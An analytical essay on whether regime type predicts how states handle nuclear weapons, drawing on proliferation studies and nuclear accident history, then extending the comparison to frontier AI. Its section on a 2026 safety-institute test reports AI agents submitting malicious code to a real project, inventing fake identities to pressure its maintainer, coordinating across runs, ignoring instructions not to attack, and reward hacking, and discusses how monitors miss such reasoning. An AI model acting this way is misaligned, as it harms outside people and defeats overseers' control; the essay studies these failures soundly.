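Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz thought a leader's own past might matter more than a country's institutions. They expected leaders who had once rebelled against a government to value national independence highly, distrust allies' promises of protection, and be comfortable with risk. *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015), a summary of their published article, reports that former rebels were five times more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than similar leaders who had never rebelled.

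Their manuscript, *When Leaders Matter* (2013), covers 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000, of whom 41, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. It gives a slightly larger ratio of 6.4. The former rebels included the dictators Mao and Qaddafi and the democratic leaders David Ben-Gurion of Israel and Charles de Gaulle of France. De Gaulle thought relying on American protection would compromise French independence.

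Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the link between leaders' rebel experience and nuclear programs held after controlling for recent civil wars and for leaders who had taken power by force. These controls matter because countries recovering from war or revolution might produce both rebel leaders and nuclear programs. The link also held among leaders who had come to power by regular means, such as elections. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz added Way and Weeks's measure of personalist rule, rebel experience remained a strong predictor, while the effect of personalism was significant only at the looser 10% level. Some of the apparent effect of institutions may therefore come from the kind of person who ends up running a personalist regime.

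There are fewer than 41 independent cases. Fuhrmann and Horowitz count 29 former rebels among the 41 leaders, but 14 of the 29 led France or Yugoslavia. Most of the French leaders were prime ministers who followed one another within four years, and six of the Yugoslavs held office in turn during a single program in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Horowitz partly addressed this by counting only the leaders who started programs, and rebel experience still mattered.

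They also found some evidence against the older consensus. In their model with the most controls, democracies were significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but the effect was not significant in a simpler model. The result for democracy seems to depend on which other variables a researcher includes.

### Wanting the bomb and managing it

Strong motives and weak checks explain why personalist rulers start nuclear programs, but those rulers are bad at finishing them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, used documents and interviews to reconstruct the Iraqi and Libyan programs. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* explains her finding that Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi both weakened the state to concentrate power in their own hands. Saddam fragmented Iraq's government, while Qaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions in pursuit of a "stateless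 state". As a result, neither could easily oversee his scientists. Qaddafi's method did more damage, and Libya's program failed badly. Iraq was close to a major breakthrough when the 1991 Gulf War ended its program.

This weakness has protected the world so far, but it would become dangerous if such a ruler acquired a nuclear weapon. A government that cannot tell whether its scientists are making progress may also not know whether they are following safety rules or selling designs. This is an inference, because neither Iraq nor Libya ever had a nuclear weapon.

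Some evidence about conduct comes from states that could build a bomb but have not, a condition known as nuclear latency. *When personalism matters* (2024), an article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, counts a state as latent if it can enrich uranium or extract plutonium, even on a laboratory scale. Between 1945 and 2000, latency raised a state's yearly chance of starting a military dispute with any particular country from about 15 in 100,000 to 21 in 100,000. When the analysis allowed this effect to vary by regime, it was statistically detectable only in highly personalist states. The article suggests that latency emboldens already aggressive rulers whom nobody at home can restrain.

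This is closer to a test of stewardship, although the disputes involved ordinary military force. The evidence is also fragile, because the effect was significant only at the 10% level even in highly personalist states, and it narrowly missed that level in one robustness check. The causation might also be reversed, since a ruler who expects a conflict has a reason to build an enrichment plant first.

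### Threats and promises

Personalist dictators again differ from other leaders in research on whether other countries believe a government's threats. Many scholars had thought that democracies' threats were more believable, because voters can punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down, which makes the leader less likely to bluff. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

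Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that most dictators, like democratic leaders, can be punished at home for backing down from a threat. Senior officials can remove a leader if they can conspire without being caught and expect to keep their jobs afterward. Khrushchev's colleagues did this in 1964 with the cooperation of the secret police, and nearly all of them stayed in office. Trying it under Stalin, who controlled the police himself, would have been close to suicidal. Foreign governments also have to be able to see that a leader could be punished, so new and unstable regimes should have trouble making their threats believable.

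Weeks tested this on disputes between 1946 and 1999 by looking at how often the threatened country responded with military action. She adjusted for factors such as military strength, alliances and what the dispute was about.

| Government making the threat | Estimated chance that the target responded with military action |
|---|---|
| Established democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
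| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Weeks doubts that targets resisted personalist rulers because the rulers' armies were weak rather than because their threats were hard to believe, since relative military strength did not predict resistance to the other regimes. Her results give no reason to believe a threat from an established democracy more than one from a single-party state.

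The evidence on promises is more favourable to democracies than the evidence on threats. Way and Weeks cite work by Steven Miller and Scott Sagan, who argue that democracies keep their commitments more durably once they have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most of the world's states have given up the right to build nuclear weapons. The known programs fit this claim. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued the bomb while members, whereas India, a democracy, built one without ever joining. Democracies may just be less willing to sign a treaty they expect to break, but the result is much the same for anyone relying on their signature.

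Secrecy could explain why single-party states match democracies at making credible threats but not at keeping promises. A threat is public, so the officials around a leader will know if he backs down. A secret violation embarrasses nobody until it is exposed, which is less likely without a free press, and those same officials may have approved it. Leonid Brezhnev's Soviet Union was the kind of single-party regime whose threats Weeks found credible, but it cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention. The officials who could have removed Brezhnev had no wish to punish him for it.

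### Which parts of stewardship do these studies cover?

A government can seek nuclear weapons without handling them badly. Britain, for example, sought them and has never used them in war. Seeking them is a failure of stewardship mainly when a government has promised not to, and many of the programs in these studies began before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed.

| Study | Outcome studied | Part of stewardship |
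|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way; Jo and Gartzke | Seeking nuclear weapons | None directly |
| Way and Weeks | Seeking nuclear weapons | None directly |
| Fuhrmann and Horowitz | Seeking nuclear weapons | None directly |
| *When personalism matters* | Starting disputes while able to build a bomb | Restraint in use, though only of ordinary force |
| Weeks | Whether targets resist threats | Keeping commitments, indirectly |
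| Miller and Sagan | Staying faithful to a treaty | Keeping commitments |
| Braut-Hegghammer | Running a weapons program | Accident prevention and security, by inference |

The best statistical evidence therefore covers the outcome that is least informative about stewardship. None of these studies counted accidents or thefts, or measured how nuclear states treated the people under their power, so they can't show how well regime type predicts those things.

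### Few programs and disputed dates

There are only 15 to 17 program starts to explain, so dating a few of them differently can change which regimes they are attributed to. Jo and Gartzke, for example, date Iran's program to 1974, under the Shah, a monarch who dominated his government much as a personalist dictator does. Singh and Way date it to 1985, under the Islamic Republic. Way and Weeks do not classify that regime as personalist, although they concede that many scholars would describe Ayatollah Khomeini's rule that way. Fuhrmann and Horowitz date the program to 1989. The lists also differ in which countries they include. Singh and Way count Egypt and Libya among the states that pursued nuclear weapons, but Jo and Gartzke do not. Only Jo and Gartzke list Sweden and Yugoslavia as having had full programs.

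Scholars also disagree about when a state counts as having nuclear weapons. Jacques Hymans, in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, writes that analysts traditionally drew the line at a country's first test but have increasingly looked at whether it has enough material for a bomb. Singh and Way count Pakistan as having nuclear weapons by 1987, eleven years before its first test.

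Way and Weeks dealt with these disagreements by running their analysis on both lists, and the results were similar. Their main finding probably does not depend on the choice of dates, though the exact size of the effect does.

### Regimes change while arsenals remain

A forecast from regime type also assumes that the regime will last. Stalin ordered the Soviet bomb and Mao the Chinese one, so both count as products of personalist rule, but each man's successors have controlled the weapons for far longer than he did. Collective leadership can also turn back into one-man rule. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that the outbreak of civil conflict gives dictators a chance to concentrate power by changing what the elites around them want and can do. A government that seemed to have working internal checks when it acquired a weapon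 could lose them in a crisis, when they matter most.

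## Can a well-intentioned organization still cause a catastrophe?

The cross-country studies did not count accidents, and knowing a government's motives may not help much in predicting them. An organizational accident is a failure that no one intended but that results from how an organization works. Sociologists disagree about whether good management can prevent such accidents with the most dangerous technologies. If it can't, a democracy or a company with a safety mission could cause a disaster while living up to its values.

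### Perrow's normal accidents

Early on March 28, 1979, the main water pumps stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the controls sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The operators concluded from a gauge that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

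Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote a paper for the presidential commission on the accident, thought it was a mistake to blame the operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them, because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see, and tight coupling means that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

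A system that is complex or tightly coupled, but not both, is easier to manage. A dam is tightly coupled, since nobody can stop the water once the wall breaks, but engineers understand fairly well how dams fail. A university is complex, but people have weeks to fix a mistake in a department's timetable. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to understand a combination of faults that their training had not covered. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they happen often.

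Perrow also thought that no style of management could solve the problem. A complex system needs people on the spot who are free to improvise, because only they can see what is going wrong. If the system is also tightly coupled, it needs strict central rules, because there is no time for discussion. An organization can't fully provide both. He concluded that societies should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

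### The case for high reliability

Other researchers were struck by how rarely some organizations that do dangerous work failed. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where young and inexperienced crews land jets on a moving deck at night. Their work became the basis of high reliability theory. Its proponents think that "extremely safe operations are possible, even with extremely hazardous technologies", if the organization has the right design and management, according to a definition quoted by UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute.

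According to the theory, leaders need to put safety ahead of output and pay for backups and constant training. Junior staff need the authority to stop an operation and a culture in which they will admit mistakes. On one carrier, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The commander diverted the planes in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and he commended the sailor the next day.

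Backups are very effective if they fail independently. If a warning system has three independent checks and each misses an error once in 100 times, an error gets past all three once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if a single cause, such as a power cut or a shared false assumption, disables all the checks once in 1,000 times, the overall failure rate is about one in 1,000, and adding a fourth or fifth check hardly improves it. Backups can also make people less careful, because each assumes someone else will catch the mistake.

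### Two incidents in the American nuclear forces

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to test the two theories on the handling of American nuclear weapons. High reliability theory should have done well there, because the armed forces had plenty of money, strict discipline, isolated bases and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war. Sagan looked for close calls and asked whether the backups had worked and whether the organization had learned from what went wrong.

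One false alarm came on October 28, 1962, the last morning of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The United States had hurriedly turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, toward Cuba to watch for missiles.

1. Operators at Moorestown were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba.
2. At the same moment a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for an attack.
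3. The office that normally warned them about passing satellites had been busy with other crisis work and had sent no warning.
4. Just before 9:00 a.m. they told the North American air defense command that a missile would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02.
5. Other radars that should have confirmed or contradicted the report were not working.
6. At 9:02 nothing exploded, and Moorestown soon reported its mistake.

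Each of these faults was minor, and the test tape was there for training, which high reliability theory recommends. Sensors near Tampa worked as a backup by showing that no bomb had gone off, but they could only do this after the predicted impact. A commander who thought more missiles were coming might not have waited that long.

The second incident began with a precaution. American commanders relied on a radar at Thule, in Greenland, to warn them of Soviet missiles. They worried that if they lost contact with Thule, they would not know whether the Soviets had destroyed it or a cable had failed. From 1961 they kept a B-52 bomber circling near the base so that its crew could report whether Thule was still there. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs because it also belonged to the force that the United States kept in the air in case of a surprise attack.

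On January 21, 1968, a bomber crew member put foam cushions near a heating vent, and they caught fire. The plane filled with smoke and lost electrical power. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the runway. The conventional explosives in its bombs blew up and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if the plane had hit the radar station instead. They would have lost contact with both Thule and the bomber whose crew was supposed to find out why the base had gone silent. If one of the bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, sensors at the base would have signaled a nuclear detonation. The crash would have caused all three signals, but they would have pointed to a Soviet attack. Safety features in the bombs made a nuclear explosion unlikely, and radars in Alaska and England might have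 shown that no missiles were coming. Still, the plane sent to prevent a false alarm could have caused a very convincing one. According to the fact sheet *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States ended its airborne alert the next day but kept armed bombers waiting on runways.

The Thule response is an example of learning, but the lesson of Moorestown did not last. On November 9, 1979, seventeen years after Moorestown, a training program got into the live warning computers at the air defense command in Colorado, and screens there and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers established that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced two more false alarms. The command built a separate site for running tests only after these incidents, to keep simulated attacks off the live warning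 equipment.

### But no bomb went off

High reliability theorists can answer that the weapons never exploded by accident and that every false alarm ended without a launch. They would count close calls in such dangerous work as successes. La Porte also replied in 1994 that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. He and his colleagues had described how some organizations achieved remarkable records, and had never promised that good management could rule out accidents.

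This objection has force because normal accident theory is hard to refute. A supporter can treat a disaster as proof, a narrow escape as near proof, and a long quiet period as a sign only that the accident has not happened yet. Sagan's test partly avoids this problem, because he also examined how the escapes happened. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* says that in several bomber accidents "at least some of the safety systems worked", which could support either theory. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode before a single switch stopped it, so the safety design worked, but with far less margin than its designers had intended.

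There have also been too few accidents to show that the risk of a nuclear explosion was low. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. If each had carried the same chance of one, this record would rule out only a chance above about 9% at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/32)). The evidence is weaker still because some of the early bombs did not have their nuclear cores installed and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. UNIDIR compares confidence based on the years since 1945 to that of a turkey, which has more reason to trust the farmer each day until it is slaughtered for Thanksgiving.

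Perrow's theory explains why the close calls took forms nobody had planned for, and high reliability theory explains why there were so few disasters, so neither fully accounts for the record. In his later review *On the Brink*, Sagan argued that "accidents will happen" and that American nuclear policy too often seemed to be based on the opposite assumption. A policy based on Sagan's view would limit the damage an accident could do, for example by keeping fewer weapons ready to fire at short notice, and would not depend on knowing how likely an accident is.

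### Does it matter who governs?

False alarms have happened under very different governments. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm. In January 1995, when Russia had an elected president, its radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile from an American submarine.

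The aftermaths differed more. The American press reported the November 1979 alarm within days, and a Senate report on the false alarms appeared the following October. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork, and the public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

Six accidents outside the nuclear forces allow a fuller comparison, as long as their causes and their aftermath stay separate.

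| Accident | How it arose | Disclosure and learning |
|---|---|---|
| Windscale, Britain, 1957 | Operators heated a reactor's graphite core to release stored energy, with too few instruments to see the fuel overheating, and it caught fire | The government banned local milk within days, but withheld the full inquiry report until 1988 |
| Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | The cooling failed on a tank of nuclear waste, which dried out and exploded | The government admitted nothing publicly until 1989 |
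| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | A valve stuck open and a light misled the operators | A public commission reported within seven months, and the industry set up an institute to share lessons between plants |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | Workers at a military laboratory removed a filter, and a later shift started the equipment without it | Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government admitted the military's role only in 1992 |
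| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Operators tested a source of emergency power on a reactor whose control rods could briefly raise its output | Moscow announced the accident after Sweden detected the fallout, and at first put most of the blame on the operators |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | A tsunami flooded the backup generators of a plant whose owner had calculated that such a wave was possible | A parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company and its regulators, and Japan replaced the regulator |

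The causes look much the same on both sides. Managers at Windscale, which made plutonium for British bombs, were under pressure to produce more, as were those at the Soviet plant near Kyshtym. The missing filter at Sverdlovsk, described in the defector Ken Alibek's memoir, was a shift-change mistake that could happen in any factory. At least 66 people died. Chernobyl resembles the Thule crash, because the Chernobyl operators were testing a safety feature. Even in Japan, a rich democracy with a free press, the company that ran Fukushima and its regulators had for years before the accident been too close to each other to act on warnings.

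Soviet secrecy helped cause Chernobyl. A 1975 accident at a reactor near Leningrad had revealed some of the flaws in Chernobyl's design, but the authorities did not properly explain them to operators elsewhere. In the United States, a warning also failed to reach operators, though no state secret was involved. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio as later did at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time.

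The Soviet accidents stand out more for what followed them. Part of that difference comes from comparing military sites with civilian ones. Windscale, Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk all belonged to weapons programs, and the British and Soviet governments both hid information about them. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the Windscale report partly because he feared it would spoil Britain's chances of getting American nuclear secrets. But people near Windscale knew about the fire within days and stopped drinking the milk, while many villagers near Kyshtym stayed for months on contaminated land without knowing why it was dangerous. The two civilian plants, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, show the same difference.

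Democracies sometimes withheld what they knew, too. The CIA learned about the Kyshtym explosion within a few years but kept quiet. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet scientist, brought it to wide attention in 1976.

These six accidents are famous cases, not a representative sample, so we can't reliably infer from them which kind of government has more accidents. They do suggest that regime type predicts how much outsiders will learn after an accident better than it predicts whether one will happen. What outsiders learn still matters for prevention, because operators can't avoid a fault that nobody has told them about. But a country can hold elections and still lack independent inspectors, as Japan did. A forecaster would probably learn more from whether a plant has such inspectors and regularly reports near misses than from whether its country holds elections.

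### An accident at a safety institute

Good intentions are not enough to prevent accidents with frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body in a democracy, exists to find dangerous abilities in AI models before the public can use them. In July 2026, agents that it was testing took action against real people and organizations on the open internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic called the model's behavior "a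 severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). AISI has found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

As at Chernobyl, people created the danger while checking on safety. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to know what the models could do at their most capable. The agents therefore didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time.

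Several other conditions contributed:

- AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier, weaker models, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody was watching the test with tools built for the purpose. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual data transfers on July 28.
- Mistakes in the task instructions led some agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.
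- AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, since it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

Much of this fits Perrow's idea of interactive complexity. One agent posted public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. So runs that were supposed to be separate began to affect each other through the internet.

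But the coupling was fairly loose. A human maintainer had to approve malicious code before it could enter the project, which allowed time for suspicion. AISI shut down every run within an hour of the alert. It admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". If the maintainer had been another AI agent that approved changes in seconds, the same mistakes could have had much worse consequences.

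### Was it the organization or the model?

Unlike Perrow's valves and pumps, Mythos 5 was pursuing a goal: it was trying to finish a task. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) therefore examines how much the model itself contributed. In the full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model in a simulation from just before its attack and added evidence to its notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said when asked that attacking would harm a real person, but it attacked in every trial. When the notes also included an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

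Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1. Because the rates differed so much under the same conditions, the test's design cannot be the only cause of the behavior. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one.

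A model's faults can also come from how its developer works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them, and some tasks rewarded models for cheating. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. When the company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks, the model attacked simulated outside systems to get a better score. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the real incidents, though it has not shown this for Mythos 5.

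The two organizations also seem to have relied on each other to catch mistakes. AISI counted partly on the model's alignment training. Anthropic had spent months hardening its own systems, but it says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models got into real computer systems during tests built by a partner. The partner had told the models they had no internet access but had connected them by mistake. One case happened in January 2026, but nobody could learn from it until Anthropic found it in August. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

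Adding a second AI to watch the first may help less than it would if the two failed independently. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor evidence, that its targets were part of a simulation. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior in one of the company's incidents, because the model's mistaken reasoning would have seemed to justify it. The agent and the monitor could then both fail for the same reason, like the radar and the bomber at Thule.

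AISI published its account a week after discovering the incident and sought an outside review from the evaluation organization METR, a useful check on an institute investigating itself. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reported that the institute had introduced real-time monitoring, redesigned its evaluations and tightened control of internet access, and could resume most testing. High reliability theorists would recommend the monitoring. Restricting internet access is closer to Perrow's advice, because it removes a connection through which a failure could spread. But this restriction cannot remove the danger entirely. OpenAI has disclosed that its models once escaped from a sealed test environment through a flaw nobody knew about.

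## How far does the nuclear record carry over to AI?

Governments keep nuclear weapons mainly so that they never have to fire them. A warhead that spends forty years in a silo may have done everything its owner wanted by deterring attack. But an AI model is worth nothing to its owner until people use it, and the owner wants them to use it constantly. This difference is the biggest obstacle to using the restraint of nuclear states to predict how actors will handle frontier AI.

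### A weapon that works by going unused

The Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and North Korea have gone a combined 187 years without making a nuclear attack. Researchers can count those years because nobody could miss a nuclear attack, but AI has no equivalent event. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson quotes press reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, alongside software from Palantir, in its war against Iran. The Pentagon said it had struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered. Whatever Claude's role in the war, programmers were using it at the same time, and no single event marked the point when it became a weapon.

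Every government that has AI uses it, so counting years of non-use could not separate careful governments from reckless ones. A forecaster has to look at how a government uses AI, which is a matter of degree and much harder to measure.

Arms control runs into the same problem, because military and civilian AI often work in exactly the same way, so inspectors could not check one without prying into the other. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe discuss this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would make military systems recognizable, for example with watermarks or separate hardware. Nuclear inspectors have a much easier task,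 since a warhead looks nothing like a power station.

### Would the attacker be caught and punished?

Waltz's theory requires that a victim can identify its attacker and retaliate. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that sabotage, assassination and cyberattacks could stay hidden, which weakens any threat to punish them. AI makes some of these attacks easier. According to Ferguson, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a respected operating system, that would let an attacker crash any computer running it.

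Punishment for cyberattacks is also milder than nuclear retaliation, so it has to be more likely in order to deter. Nuclear retaliation is so destructive that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of it can deter. If the attacker's loss from retaliation for a cyberattack would be only twice its gain, the chance of retaliation has to be at least one in three, or 1/(1 + 2). A victim that could identify its attackers only a quarter of the time would then fail to deter them, even if it retaliated every time it identified them.

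Nuclear retaliation itself looks more secure. Leopold Aschenbrenner has claimed that superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this (in Kreps and colleagues). An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the operation. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its launch systems from outside networks. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

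Perfect missile defense would not make an attacker safe either, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not make it safe to invade a country like North Korea. This part of Waltz's argument holds up best, because it depends on old, simple weapons that AI does not make less destructive.

Leaders could still act on a mistaken belief that their weapons had become vulnerable. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) warns that a frightened government might let more officers order a launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Either step would make retaliation more certain and an accidental war more likely.

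### Copies, companies and the speed of the spread

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly, as Waltz wanted. The Soviet Union took four years to end the American monopoly, but Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. By June 2026, Ferguson thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it.

AI models are easier to copy than weapons, which explains part of the difference. The owner of a stolen warhead will probably notice that it is gone, but a thief can copy a model's weights while leaving the original in place, then make as many more copies as there are computers to run them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a spy could get into most AI companies' projects with a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging program Slack. The thief could then send others a finished model, whereas A. Q. Khan had to ship centrifuges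 by sea to customers who struggled to make them work.

Private companies hold the strongest AI models, a situation Waltz's theory did not cover. He expected rulers to be careful because they could lose their cities. A company has no cities to lose, and it may fear a competitor more than a foreign army. It also shares its models for commercial reasons. Ferguson reports that Anthropic gave more than 50 large organizations access to Mythos so they could repair their software. That was a precaution, but it also put the model within reach of many more people.

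Fearon worries most about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Deterrence works poorly against people who are hard to find or willing to die. Still, few organizations can train the best models, because training takes huge data centers and scarce chips. Waltz's condition that there be few holders is therefore partly met for building frontier AI, but it fails once someone has released or stolen a model.

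### Can the fear of losing control replace the fear of retaliation?

A state that lost control of a very powerful AI could be among its victims. In principle, this could make rulers careful for the reason Waltz gave, that recklessness would destroy what they have. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger of losing control is greatest in an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems do all the research to build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster, ten years of development would fit into one, and the people supervising it might not be able to keep up.

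The fear of losing control of AI is weaker than the fear of a nuclear enemy. American leaders could see Soviet missiles, but the chance of losing control is an estimate, possibly made by the people who most want to build the system. Holding back also offers less protection. A country could usually expect to avoid a nuclear war if it did not start one, but it could stop its own AI project and still suffer if a rival lost control.

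Suppose two countries each run a project with a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would harm both. The total risk is 19% (1 − 0.9²). If one country stops, it gives up its project and falls behind its rival, but it still faces a 10% risk, about half of the original danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a 10% risk. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who told Robert Oppenheimer that they should not test the first atomic bomb if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times larger. But Compton could wait for calculations because Germany's defeat had removed the rival that the project was meant to beat.

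### Why regime type may matter more for AI

A ruler cannot use a nuclear weapon to control a city's people, because it would destroy the city. Waltz could therefore predict how Idi Amin would treat Britain without considering how he treated Ugandans. But a government can use AI on its own people every day, to recognize their faces, read their messages and decide whom to question.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens in China. It compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 that security agencies, such as the police, signed with makers of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation, local security agencies' purchases of this AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

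Fast-growing cities might have both more protests and more money for technology, which would produce the same pattern. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home, but it is unlikely to affect what software the police buy three months later. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures, their combinations and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38. However, it depended on how a computer randomly divided the data, and the median over 100 such divisions was 0.24, so an effect somewhat above 0.2 is the safer reading.

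Weather that usually led to protests did so less in areas where security agencies already had more AI, which suggests that the technology worked.

| What local agencies had bought | Change in the effect of protest-friendly weather, for each extra standard deviation bought |
|---|---|
| Facial-recognition AI for security agencies | About a quarter smaller |
| The same AI together with surveillance cameras | More than half smaller |
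| Surveillance cameras alone | No clear reduction |
| Facial-recognition AI for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |

The last row tests whether modern, well-run cities simply have fewer protests. The evidence that AI suppressed unrest is still weaker than the evidence that unrest led to purchases. In the simplest version of the test, the result for security agencies was significant only at the 10% level. The difference between the estimates for security agencies and other public bodies is also not significant at the usual 5% level if the two estimates are treated as independent.

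Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. This supports Anthropic's argument that AI could let governments repress people without relying on large numbers of enforcers. Two years after its first security contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI company had also produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Autocracies therefore don't have to choose between repression and innovation, because each can help the other.

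Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their study includes no democracies, so it cannot show how much less facial recognition an elected government would have bought after similar protests. Facial recognition is also a much narrower technology than frontier AI. Still, a one-party state has a stronger motive than an elected government to stop protests, and fewer courts and newspapers to restrain it. Of the five parts of stewardship, the treatment of people under an actor's power is the one for which forecasts from regime type have the best support.

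AI might also change the regime, by letting a leader replace the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Nuclear weapons never gave a leader that opportunity. Fearon cites research on coups in which a president, general or company head commands an AI workforce loyal to one person. An elected government that replaced its soldiers and officials with such systems would lose one of its internal checks.

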